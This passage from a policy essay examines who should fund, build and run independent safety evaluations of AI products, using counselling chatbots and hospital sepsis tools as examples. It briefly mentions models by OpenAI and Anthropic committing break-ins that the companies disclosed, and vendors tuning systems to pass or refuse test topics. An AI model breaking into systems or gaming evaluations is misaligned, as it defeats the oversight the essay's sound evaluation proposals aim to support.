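| Connecticut | No | October 2027 to March 2031 | Injury, property damage, privacy and others | Probably, if the vendor volunteers and an IVO offers the test |

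Illinois and the federal bill define a catastrophic risk in almost the same way. It must involve about 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident such as a cyberattack or the release of a biological weapon. A counselling chatbot that contributed to 60 suicides in 60 separate conversations would almost certainly fall outside both definitions, as would a benefits chatbot that wrongly turned away thousands of families.

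States could still fill this gap if the bill passed. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the bill would bar states from adding their own audits for catastrophic risk but let them regulate how organizations use AI. A state could therefore require an outside test before a clinic offered patients a counselling chatbot.

### Can a licence make up for the developer's choice?

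The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* mainly objects that an independent verification organization (IVO) that depends on developers for work has a financial reason to be lenient. Credit-rating agencies had the same reason to please the companies that issued bonds.

Connecticut's pilot could make this easier because each IVO proposes its own standard. Suppose three IVOs allow counselling chatbots to miss 2%, 5% and 10% of simulated crises, respectively. A vendor whose chatbot misses 8% will hire the third. The state could prevent this by refusing to approve the 10% limit, but its officials would need to know enough about suicide risk to see that it was too high.

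Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes IVOs, replies that the federal bill would license competing verifiers and let the government revoke the licence of any whose work proves unreliable. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that the bill would use industry specialists' expertise while the Commerce Department set the licensing criteria. Competition might also encourage IVOs to improve their methods, and a fixed public standard limits how far they can compete by being lenient.

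The threat of losing a licence deters careless work only if someone discovers it. Catastrophes are rare, so a careless IVO could keep its licence for years. The FRONTIER Act would also protect licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes, except in cases of wilful misconduct. Without that protection, few organizations might accept the work, since one claim could bankrupt them. But it also gives IVOs one less reason to be careful, so preventing careless work would depend more on Commerce's own checks. The bill would require a government watchdog to report every year on whether IVOs were really independent of the AI industry.

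Revocation might work better for sector-specific tests because everyday harms are more common. Connecticut can withdraw an IVO's approval if a product causes the kind of harm the IVO said it had tested for, and the harm exposes a serious flaw in the IVO's methods. Someone would still have to show that the product caused the harm.

### The case for voluntary evaluation

An earlier draft of the federal bill also provided for licensed IVOs. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported industry opposition to the draft's auditing and data-sharing requirements. Companies have some good arguments for keeping evaluation voluntary. An evaluation report might expose trade secrets or security weaknesses. A law could also make companies pay for immature tests and keep using them after better ones appeared.

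Voluntary evaluation can also start sooner. METR has already worked inside Anthropic, while Illinois won't require audits until 2028. A company can change a private contract in weeks if the test is poor. Even Kalkar and colleagues, who want compulsory evaluation for risky uses, think a developer's own testing is sometimes enough.

Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, reply that the public learned about break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models only because the companies chose to disclose them. Freedman runs Fathom, which has an interest in more states adopting IVOs. Their argument is still sound, since nobody outside a company can tell what it has chosen not to disclose.

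The voluntary system works least well for the products that most need testing. A vendor that expects a bad score can decline to take part, as some legal AI companies did in Vals AI's study. Voluntary evaluation seems more reasonable for an AI system that drafts office emails than for one that talks to suicidal people.

### A compulsory fund that assigns evaluators

Kalkar and colleagues want companies to pay for evaluations without choosing who carries them out. Under their scheme:

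1. A law makes companies pay fees into a fund in advance, with larger or more complicated jobs costing more.
2. An oversight body decides which evaluators are qualified for each kind of work. Someone qualified to test classroom tutors would need separate approval to test cybersecurity.
3. A separate fund administrator invites bids. Each evaluator submits a plan that states the question, the product version, the people affected and the methods.
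4. A committee rejects bids that lack the necessary expertise or security, and only then compares prices. If several evaluators qualify, it can rotate the work among them.
5. The administrator pays as the evaluator completes each stage, whatever it finds. The administrator never needs to see the findings.

A company could object if the chosen evaluator had a documented conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but it couldn't pick a replacement. Evaluators wouldn't be paid more for finding more failures, because that would give them a reason to exaggerate, a bias that rules against pleasing the client don't address.

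The fund would have five accounts.

| Account | What it pays for | Example for counselling chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Core verification | Evaluations | Testing this year's products |
| Protected reserve | Replication, retesting and response to incidents | A second team regrades disputed conversations |
| Shared methods and new entrants | Open grants for methods, training and tests of evaluators' skill | University clinicians write cases with veiled suicidal hints |
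| Public reporting | Combined results from many evaluations | A yearly report on common failures |
| Administration and oversight | Running the fund, security, audits and appeals | Staff handle a vendor's objection |

The third account could change who builds sector-specific tests by funding a test that any evaluator could use, written by people who have no product to sell. The reserve could then pay someone else to check the test, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto that check.

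A levy could also spread the cost more fairly than a flat fee. Suppose a country has 20 counselling chatbots, each evaluation costs $100,000, and the vendors earn $200 million a year between them. A 1% levy on revenue would raise the $2 million needed. A start-up with $500,000 in revenue would pay $5,000, whereas a flat $100,000 fee would take a fifth of its revenue. If only half the fund went to evaluations, the levy would have to be 2%. Kalkar and colleagues don't propose how to divide the money among the accounts.

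Kalkar and Chowdhury, two of the scheme's designers, work for Humane Intelligence, a company that evaluates AI systems. A compulsory fund could bring the company business, so their estimate of how much evaluation society needs deserves the same caution as a vendor's.

### Have other industries tried this?

One of the scheme's main models is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a US nonprofit that inspects the firms that audit listed companies. Congress created it in 2002 after accounting scandals at companies such as Enron. Listed companies and brokers must pay its fees, and the federal securities regulator oversees its budget.

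The PCAOB shows that a law can make companies fund an overseer without giving them control of it. But the PCAOB doesn't assign auditors, and listed companies still hire and pay their own. Similarly, US drug companies have paid fees since 1992 that help fund the FDA's reviews, but they still run their own trials.

Britain's financial regulator comes closer to the proposal. It can order an outside review of a bank and choose the reviewer, and the bank has to pay. But it can also let the bank choose the reviewer, and it uses these reviews for particular concerns rather than for every product. The Gujarat experiment combined central payment with random assignment, but only for pollution audits. The scheme for AI combines parts that have worked elsewhere, but nobody has tried them all together.

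### Delay, scarce evaluators and political pressure

Most of the bodies the fund needs don't exist yet. Besides the administrator and the oversight body, Kalkar and colleagues want organizations to certify evaluators, check testing methods and settle disputes over access. They also note that leading labs release a new model about every two months. If the fund took four months to choose an evaluator, the product might be out of date before testing began.

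The administrator could reduce the delay by assigning an evaluator to a vendor for a year or two, so that the evaluator is ready when a new version appears. Kalkar and colleagues would also introduce the requirements in stages, starting with those that someone can already check, such as evaluators' expertise and record-keeping. A small sector could start with one test and a handful of evaluators.

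But there may not be a handful of qualified evaluators, and a fund achieves little if the few that exist all depend on the same vendors. Kalkar and colleagues propose paying for training and letting specialists bid together, so that a hospital's suicide-prevention team could join a company that knows how to test chatbots. That would help over several years, but the first round of evaluations would still have to rely on existing evaluators.

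A public fund also makes evaluators depend on the state, which may have bought the chatbot under test. A new government could appoint an administrator who considers some harms unimportant. To protect the overseer from political changes and limits on government pay, Kalkar and colleagues suggest that it could be a nonprofit like ABET, which accredits engineering degrees. A legislature would still have to make the fees compulsory, and could repeal them. Fixed terms for committee members and published rules for assigning work would make interference easier to notice but couldn't rule it out.

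### Joint funding from opposing sides

Air-pollution research offers another model, though it is only an analogy for AI. The Health Effects Institute in Boston studies how pollution affects health, with money from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the worldwide motor vehicle industry. According to Kalkar and colleagues, its separate research and review committees work independently of the funders and of each other, so the people who back a study don't judge its results.

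The institute's best-known case began with a 1993 Harvard study of about 8,000 adults in six US cities. After adjusting for smoking and other factors, the researchers found that death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. The government used the study to support stricter limits on fine particles. Industry groups and some members of Congress demanded the raw data, but Harvard had promised the participants confidentiality.

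Harvard gave the data to the institute instead, and the institute chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa to reanalyse it. In 2000 the team reported that it had reproduced the original findings and that they held up under many other analyses. Car makers had helped pay for an institute whose work supported stricter pollution limits.

This case suggests a way to settle disputes over private evidence, though one case can't prove that the barrier between funders and researchers always works. If a vendor and a patients' group disagreed about a chatbot's safety, they could give the saved conversations to an institute that both helped fund. The institute could choose clinicians to regrade the conversations in confidence, so neither side would have to trust an expert the other had hired.

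Splitting the cost of an evaluation between two funders works best when they want different results. Car makers generally gain from weaker pollution rules, while the environmental regulator has a duty to protect health. A state agency and its chatbot vendor may both want the chatbot to pass, so having both fund the test would do little to prevent bias. A group representing benefit claimants would be a better second funder, but it probably couldn't pay half the cost.

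Either funder can also leave if it dislikes the findings. Putting several years of funding into a trust in advance would give the institute some protection. Meta put $130 million, meant to last six years, into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about posts on Meta's platforms. Kalkar and colleagues point out that the board still depends on Meta to add more.

Delay is another problem. The reanalysis appeared seven years after the original study, which would be far too late for a chatbot. Regrading saved conversations should take far less time than reanalysing a study of thousands of people, so a similar institute might work well for disputed results, but it would be less practical as the only tester of every new version.

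### Insurers with their own money at risk

The Institute for Law & AI proposes requiring AI developers to buy liability insurance. Insurers would lose money if they judged the risk badly, whereas an independent verification organization (IVO) would collect its fee even if its evaluation was careless.

Ignoring running costs, an insurer breaks even if it charges

premium = chance of a successful claim × average payout

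Suppose a company that sells a counselling chatbot has a 3% chance each year of losing a $2 million lawsuit. Its insurer must charge $60,000 a year to cover the expected loss. If the insurer relies on a lenient safety test and estimates the chance at 1%, it will charge $20,000 and lose an average of $40,000 a year. The insurer therefore has a reason to pay for a better test, and can offer the company a lower premium for making the chatbot safer.

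The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety is an encouraging precedent from another industry. US car insurers fund the institute, which crash-tests cars and publishes the ratings. Insurers gain when crashes cause fewer injuries, so they have little reason to inflate a car maker's ratings.

The institute has also caught car makers designing for its tests. In 2012 it began a test in which the driver's side of a car's front end hits a barrier. In 2016 it tried the same crash on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had good ratings on the driver's side. Only one did well enough to earn a good rating on that side. Because the institute controlled the test's design, it was then able to add a passenger-side rating.

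AI insurers start with much less information than car insurers, who handle so many crash claims that they can check whether cars with better ratings injure fewer people. Freedman and Hadfield say insurers have no trusted outside evidence for judging catastrophic AI risks, and they hope IVOs would provide it. On that view, insurance would follow independent evaluation rather than replace it. An insurer could also hire the evaluator, which would take that choice away from the vendor.

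Insurance works less well for very large disasters. If a policy pays at most $10 million, the insurer loses the same amount whether a disaster costs $20 million or $2 billion, so it has little extra reason to prevent the larger one. Lawmakers could require more cover, but insurers might refuse to sell it, or charge so much that only the biggest companies could afford it. A small counselling vendor might then have to close even if its chatbot was safe.

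Harms that people can't trace to a chatbot are a bigger problem for sector-specific tests. Suppose only 1 in 20 families harmed by a counselling chatbot can prove what happened and win a lawsuit. The insurer then pays for 5% of the harm and has far too little reason to look for the rest. Lawmakers could make vendors keep records of conversations and make claims easier to prove, though this would somewhat reduce users' privacy.

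An insurer also has a stake in what the test measures. It wants to predict claims, so it would probably test for missed suicide risk, which can lead to a large court award. It might not test for wrong advice about food benefits, because a family that loses a few hundred dollars will seldom sue. If a safety certificate helped vendors win in court, as it might in Connecticut, an insurer could save money by insuring certified products, even if the certificates were easy to get.

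## Dividing the work of building sector evaluations

Public funds, joint institutes and insurers can take the choice of evaluator away from a vendor, but that doesn't settle who should write the test. AI companies know how their systems work, governments have classified information about weapons, and clinicians, lawyers and benefit claimants know which mistakes hurt people. Proposals about who should build evaluations differ mainly in which kind of knowledge they prioritize.

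### Matching the builder to the risk

In their report for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Thurnherr and colleagues compare four ways to build an evaluation. A government institute can build it alone, which protects secrets but costs a lot, or jointly with hired experts. A government or an AI company can instead give grants to outside groups, which then have more freedom to experiment and less supervision. An AI company can also build the evaluation itself, cheaply and with expert staff, but it has a conflict of interest.

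The report's abstract mentions nine criteria for choosing among these routes, but its text has only eight numbered criteria. The last column below applies them to a counselling chatbot, a case the report doesn't discuss.

| Criterion | Question | Counselling chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | How rare is the expertise? | Clinicians have it, mostly outside AI companies |
| Sensitive information | Does the builder need classified material? | No, though real conversations are private |
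| Urgency | Could harm come soon, with no good test available? | Yes |
| Incentives | Who gains from preventing the harm? | Patients fully, vendors partly |
| Model access | Must the builder see inside the model? | Rarely, because the harm is in the conversation |
| Cost | Who can afford to build it? | Many groups, with a grant for clinicians' time |
| Knowledge of methods | How much technical skill does it take? | Some, for simulated users and LLM judges |
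| Verifiability | Could others tell if the test didn't work? | Often, if the rubric and transcripts are public |

Decision-makers first rule out anyone who lacks the skills, clearance, access or money. Among the rest, they look for a group that is fast and is independent enough given how serious the risk is. If a capable group's interests differ from the public's, they ask whether a public body could detect a bad test, and how quickly.

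Thurnherr and colleagues consider three cases. They want governments to build the test for whether a model provides detailed instructions for advanced bioweapons, because building it may require classified information and deep access to the model. The other two cases are whether a model helps people misuse unclassified biological information and whether it helps with cyberattacks. For both, they want governments to fund several outside groups to build the tests, and perhaps to require companies to write tests that others can verify.

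A counselling test is more like the second and third cases. It needs no state secrets and little access, so the criteria favour outside groups with public funding. Some contributors to the report work for Apollo Research and SecureBio, which could receive this funding, but readers can check the reasoning.

The criteria don't cover what patients or other affected people think counts as harm. In the three cases, each evaluation is also assigned as a whole, although different people could choose the harms, write the questions and set the scoring rules.

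### Knowing the system and knowing the harm

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, argues that outside assessments can complement internal safety work but not replace it, because internal teams know their systems so well. Outsiders can confirm a developer's results, test its claims with different methods, or add expertise and staff. Under the practices the Forum describes, developers choose when to bring in outsiders and how deeply to involve them.

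Knowing a product helps people find its failures. The head of Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, said at a 2024 workshop that understanding a product well helps in understanding its potential harms, according to Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. A vendor's engineer may know, for example, that a chatbot loses the start of a long conversation, which could include a user's mention of an overdose.

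But the engineer can't judge from that knowledge how serious the failure is compared with others. The Forum itself says outsiders can be especially useful in specialized areas where developers lack data or expertise. It is discussing extreme risks such as biological weapons, but suicide prevention is also specialized.

The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI systems, puts more weight on independence. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* argues that outside evaluations gain legitimacy from having no conflicts of interest, "including in choosing which risks to evaluate for". Domain experts write the institute's rubrics, and language models calibrated against human experts' scores apply them. To simulate inexperienced users, the institute suggests taking prompts from recordings of them using AI. It also wants to define in advance which results would count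 as dangerous. The post predates February 2025, and at the time the institute thought the science was too immature to certify any system as safe.

Kalkar and colleagues think that developers and governments have defined the questions too narrowly. They warn that investment organized around the leading labs could produce evaluators who are good at answering developers' questions but can offer little help to a hospital deciding whether to use a product. They want the organizations that use AI, and the people it affects, to shape evaluations from the start. For example, they cite a proposal to test accessibility by including disabled people in the testing team and trying the product in homes and workplaces.

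Organizations that use AI also have access to evidence that developers lack. A clinic can find out which patients complained, when staff overrode the chatbot and whether anyone read its alerts. Often nobody collects this information, so Kalkar and colleagues' approach would require new record-keeping as well as new committee members.

Patients and claimants can contribute to a test even though they rarely know how to design one. A former patient doesn't need to code to explain why a chatbot's reply would have made her stop talking. In a survey the paper cites, respondents rated technical expertise as the most important condition for credible verification, which is a good reason to have technical people run the test. A harder problem is that affected people disagree with each other, and the few who join a panel may not represent the rest.

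### AILuminate, a test built by a consortium

MLCommons, the consortium behind the AILuminate safety benchmark, already combines many of these groups. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a working group that anyone could join and that chose the hazards by consensus. The hazards include suicide and self-harm, and health, legal and financial advice. The benchmark's first version tested only one message and one reply at a time, so it couldn't detect risks that emerged over a long conversation.

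MLCommons has the US tax status of a trade association, and large companies have more power in it than charities do. According to MLCommons' *Get Involved*, which lists the dues before an increase in June 2025, a company with at least 500 employees paid $90,000 a year and could vote. A nonprofit or government body of the same size paid the same but could not vote. Academics could vote without paying.

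The AILuminate working group is open to non-members, so these votes may have little direct effect on the benchmark. Influence in the group probably depends more on who has time to do the work. MLCommons' *AI Risk & Reliability* names two chairs. One is an academic, and the other, Peter Mattson, is president of MLCommons and a senior engineer at Google, whose models AILuminate grades.

Companies also sponsor AILuminate. MLCommons included Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the first results because of public interest in them, and let sponsors choose whether to be included. A sponsor outside those four could therefore stay out if it expected a poor grade.

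The first grades don't suggest that members wrote themselves an easy test. On a scale from Poor to Excellent, no model got Excellent. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that two Claude models topped the list with Very Good, while OpenAI's GPT-4o got Good.

But those grades were partly relative. The first version compared each system's unsafe answers with those of several good open models, according to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*. If the comparison models mishandle 3% of suicide prompts, a chatbot that also mishandles 3% will look respectable, even if clinicians would consider that rate far too high. If next year's comparison models mishandle 1%, the same chatbot will look poor. Relative grades push vendors to keep up with each other, but a clinic can't tell from them whether any product is safe enough.

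Under AILuminate's advertising rules, a company can't publish its grade for a chatbot whose instructions or safety features differ from the tested version, and it can't train a system simply to refuse the topics on the test. MLCommons can permanently ban companies that break the rules. A counselling benchmark could copy both rules.

In February 2026, MLCommons (2026) announced a testing service for developers and a risk label for buyers, with backing from KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. Developers will be able to use practice tests to improve their models before taking the official one. That may make products safer, but it also helps developers learn what scores well on the official test. If developers pay for the service, MLCommons will have a reason to keep them happy, just as credit-rating agencies have a reason to please the bond issuers who pay them.

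MLCommons is also moving into particular sectors. Its new finance working group makes a good case for shared tests in *Response to the FSB Consultation Report* (2026), a letter to an international body that monitors financial risks. Evidence is more credible when the seller doesn't produce it, and no single bank can efficiently pay for realistic test cases. The group also argues for testing an AI agent together with its tools and controls, in a defined setting.

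The finance group includes several banks, and a former acting head of a US banking regulator co-chairs it. The letter doesn't mention any members who represent bank customers, and it presents better testing partly as a way to speed up banks' adoption of AI. Banks have a reason to test carefully because they don't want agents that lose money. But a failure that costs the bank very little, such as an agent wrongly freezing an account, may still matter to the customer.

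### Universities and governments as builders

University researchers have built broad tests for medicine and law. Stanford's MedHELM, from 2025, is based on a list of 121 medical tasks developed with 29 clinicians. LegalBench, from 2023, has 162 tasks, and legal professionals designed many of them. Both mainly measure how well models do professional work, so a high score on either wouldn't show that a chatbot avoids the harms that matter most to patients or clients.

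Academics usually have less to gain from a particular product's success than vendors do, but that doesn't guarantee a good test. *The Benchmark Trap* cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks. More than half used a disputed definition of what they were meant to measure, or gave no definition, and almost half offered no argument or evidence that they measured it. Universities also reward new papers more than the upkeep a safety test needs.

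Governments can build tests that companies might never bother to write. In November 2026, *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark* (Sehwag, 2026) introduced SG-LegalClarify, which tests whether models notice when a legal question leaves out an important fact. It has 1,860 scenarios in ten areas of Singapore law. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) built it with Scale AI, a company that sells data and testing services to AI developers.

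IMDA both regulates and promotes Singapore's digital industry, so a test that embarrassed the industry could make its promotional work harder. It also owns the AI Verify Foundation, which helped develop AILuminate, according to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*. The British government wants AI companies to invest in the UK, while its AI Security Institute works with those companies to test models before release. Both governments can keep testing despite these conflicts, but each could separate the officials who set a pass mark from those who buy or promote AI, and publish the reasons for the mark.

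### A counselling test, stage by stage

The allocation below is one way to involve all these groups in a safety test for counselling chatbots without giving any of them control of the whole test.

| Stage | Who decides | What vendors contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing harms | Panel of clinicians, crisis-line staff, former patients and families | Written reports of failures they have seen |
| Writing cases | University clinicians and people who have been suicidal | Random samples of real conversations, with privacy protections |
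| Writing the rubric | Clinicians, with experts in LLM judges | Comments on criteria their products can't meet |
| Setting the pass mark | The panel, before anyone sees results | Data on how much answers vary |
| Holding secret items | A separate organization | Nothing |
| Running the test | An evaluator that vendors didn't choose | The exact product on sale, and technical help |
| Publishing | The evaluator | Factual corrections and a public reply |
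| Revising | The panel, on a fixed schedule | Reports of new failures and product changes |

**Harms.** Clinicians shouldn't have a majority on the panel, because they may prefer human care for professional as well as medical reasons. VERA-MH's penalty for chatbots that try to replace human support is usually sensible, but someone who once needed help at night when no therapist was available might weigh it differently. Vendors could report harms that only they can see, such as users returning forty times a day. They would submit their suggestions in writing, and the panel would publish its reasons for accepting or rejecting each one. Vendors wouldn't have a vote, so the panel wouldn't need to cap their seats as some standards committees do.

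**Cases.** Vendors' knowledge matters most here, because they have the real conversations. Ghosh and colleagues state in their appendix that AILuminate's prompts did not come from systems in real use. But a vendor shouldn't select the conversations, because even an honest one would probably search with its own crisis detector and leave out the conversations that the detector had missed.

Suppose 1 in 1,000 conversations contains a veiled hint of suicide, and the detector catches half of them. A random sample of 20,000 conversations would contain about 20 hints, including about ten that the vendor didn't know about. Reading every conversation at two minutes each would take about 670 hours, so the builders might use several language models to narrow the search and have clinicians read a random sample of the rest. They would then write fictional cases based on what they found, so that no patient's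 words appeared in the test.

**Rubric.** Suppose clinicians want the chatbot to give the number of a local crisis line. A vendor's engineer objects that the product has no record of where its users live. The clinicians could drop the criterion, or keep it because the chatbot can ask. Either way, the engineer's information improves the rubric, but the clinicians decide how to use it. They would also grade a sample of conversations by hand, as the AI Security Institute does, to check that the LLM judge applies the rubric as they intended.

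**Pass mark.** The panel decides how many missed crises are acceptable, and statisticians work out how many cases are needed to check. If a chatbot misses none, the number of independent cases needed for 95% confidence is

cases = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − highest acceptable miss rate)

A 2% limit on the miss rate requires 149 cases without a miss, and a 1% limit requires 299. A perfect record in VERA-MH's 60 conversations with high-risk personas would rule out only miss rates above about 5%, and even that assumes conversations with the same persona are independent. The panel should set its limit before it sees any product's score, because afterwards it could easily choose one that lets a popular chatbot pass.

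The organization that holds the secret test items could split the writing among ten clinicians, so that each sees only a tenth of the items. A clinician who later took a job with a vendor would then know little of the test.

**Running the test.** Evaluators already run tests that they didn't build. In *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the independent testing company Artificial Analysis lists OpenAI's HealthBench among the evaluations it uses. For counselling chatbots, a pooled fund could assign and pay the evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the evaluator record its plan before testing, explain any changes, and report planned tests separately from later exploration. They would also let the evaluator report insufficient evidence, so a vendor couldn't pass by withholding information.

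A clinic would probably need more than the short public statement that Kalkar and colleagues propose. A chatbot could pass overall while missing many veiled hints, so the statement should at least give the miss rate for each kind of case.

**Revising.** The panel would add new harms to the evaluation and retire old cases on a schedule, with funding set aside in advance. The evaluator would retest products after significant changes and check that fixing one problem hadn't caused another.

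This is an elaborate arrangement for a small sector with few independent evaluators. Starting from scratch would also take time, and Thurnherr and colleagues argue that when harm is imminent and no adequate test exists, the fastest capable builder should go first. The panel could temporarily use a vendor's public test as a starting point, as long as it was free to change the harms covered, the rubric and the pass mark. Starting from VERA-MH would save months, but the panel would have to look hard for what Spring Health had left out, because people tend to edit a first draft rather than rethink it.

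### Where a hospital tool differs

A counselling chatbot behaves much the same in Ohio as in Oregon, apart from differences such as language and local crisis services. A hospital prediction tool, like Epic's original sepsis model, can behave very differently between hospitals because its predictions depend on the patients and on how staff record their care.

Even a sepsis detection tool that works equally well everywhere can be useful in one hospital and a nuisance in another, because the ratio of false to true alerts depends on how common sepsis is. Suppose the tool flags 60% of patients who develop sepsis and 5% of those who don't. In a hospital where 3% of patients develop sepsis, it produces 18 true alerts and about 49 false ones per 1,000 patients, or 2.7 false alerts for each true one. Where only 1% develop sepsis, it produces 6 true alerts and about 50 false ones, or more than 8 false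 alerts for each true one.

A national panel should still define sepsis, decide whether to count predictions per hour or per hospital stay, and set a minimum standard. But each hospital needs to run the test on its own patients and choose its own alert threshold, because it knows how many alarms its nurses can answer. Keeping test items secret matters less, since patient records are already private and new patients arrive every day. The hospital can also compare predictions with what happened to patients, which a counselling vendor can rarely do.

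The vendor has more to do at this stage than with a chatbot, because its engineers may have to connect the tool to the hospital's records and adjust it to local patients. The hospital should test the tool on different patients from those used to adjust it. The hospital also has a conflict of interest if it has already paid for the tool. An outside statistician could run the same analysis on the hospital's computers, without taking any records away.

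Many small hospitals have nobody who could do this. In a December 2023 article in the medical journal *JAMA*, Shah, Halamka and colleagues proposed a national network of "assurance laboratories". Their co-authors included two federal health officials and Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a US group of health systems, universities and technology companies. CHAI later promoted the idea. Large health systems were obvious candidates to run the laboratories because they have the patient data, but some also develop AI tools or partner with companies that sell such tools.

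Republican members of Congress objected in 2024 that large organizations could judge their smaller competitors. That October, CHAI published a draft certification framework under which laboratories would disclose their conflicts of interest with developers. With disclosure alone, a small hospital would have to guess how much to adjust a laboratory's results for a conflict.

Dividing the work would help more. If a national panel wrote the protocol, a laboratory with ties to a vendor would have fewer ways to favour its product, though it could still choose patients likely to make the product look good. The panel could prevent much of that by requiring the laboratory to include every eligible patient from a fixed period. The small hospital would still need to check the tool on its own patients, because even an unbiased result from a large teaching hospital might not apply to them.
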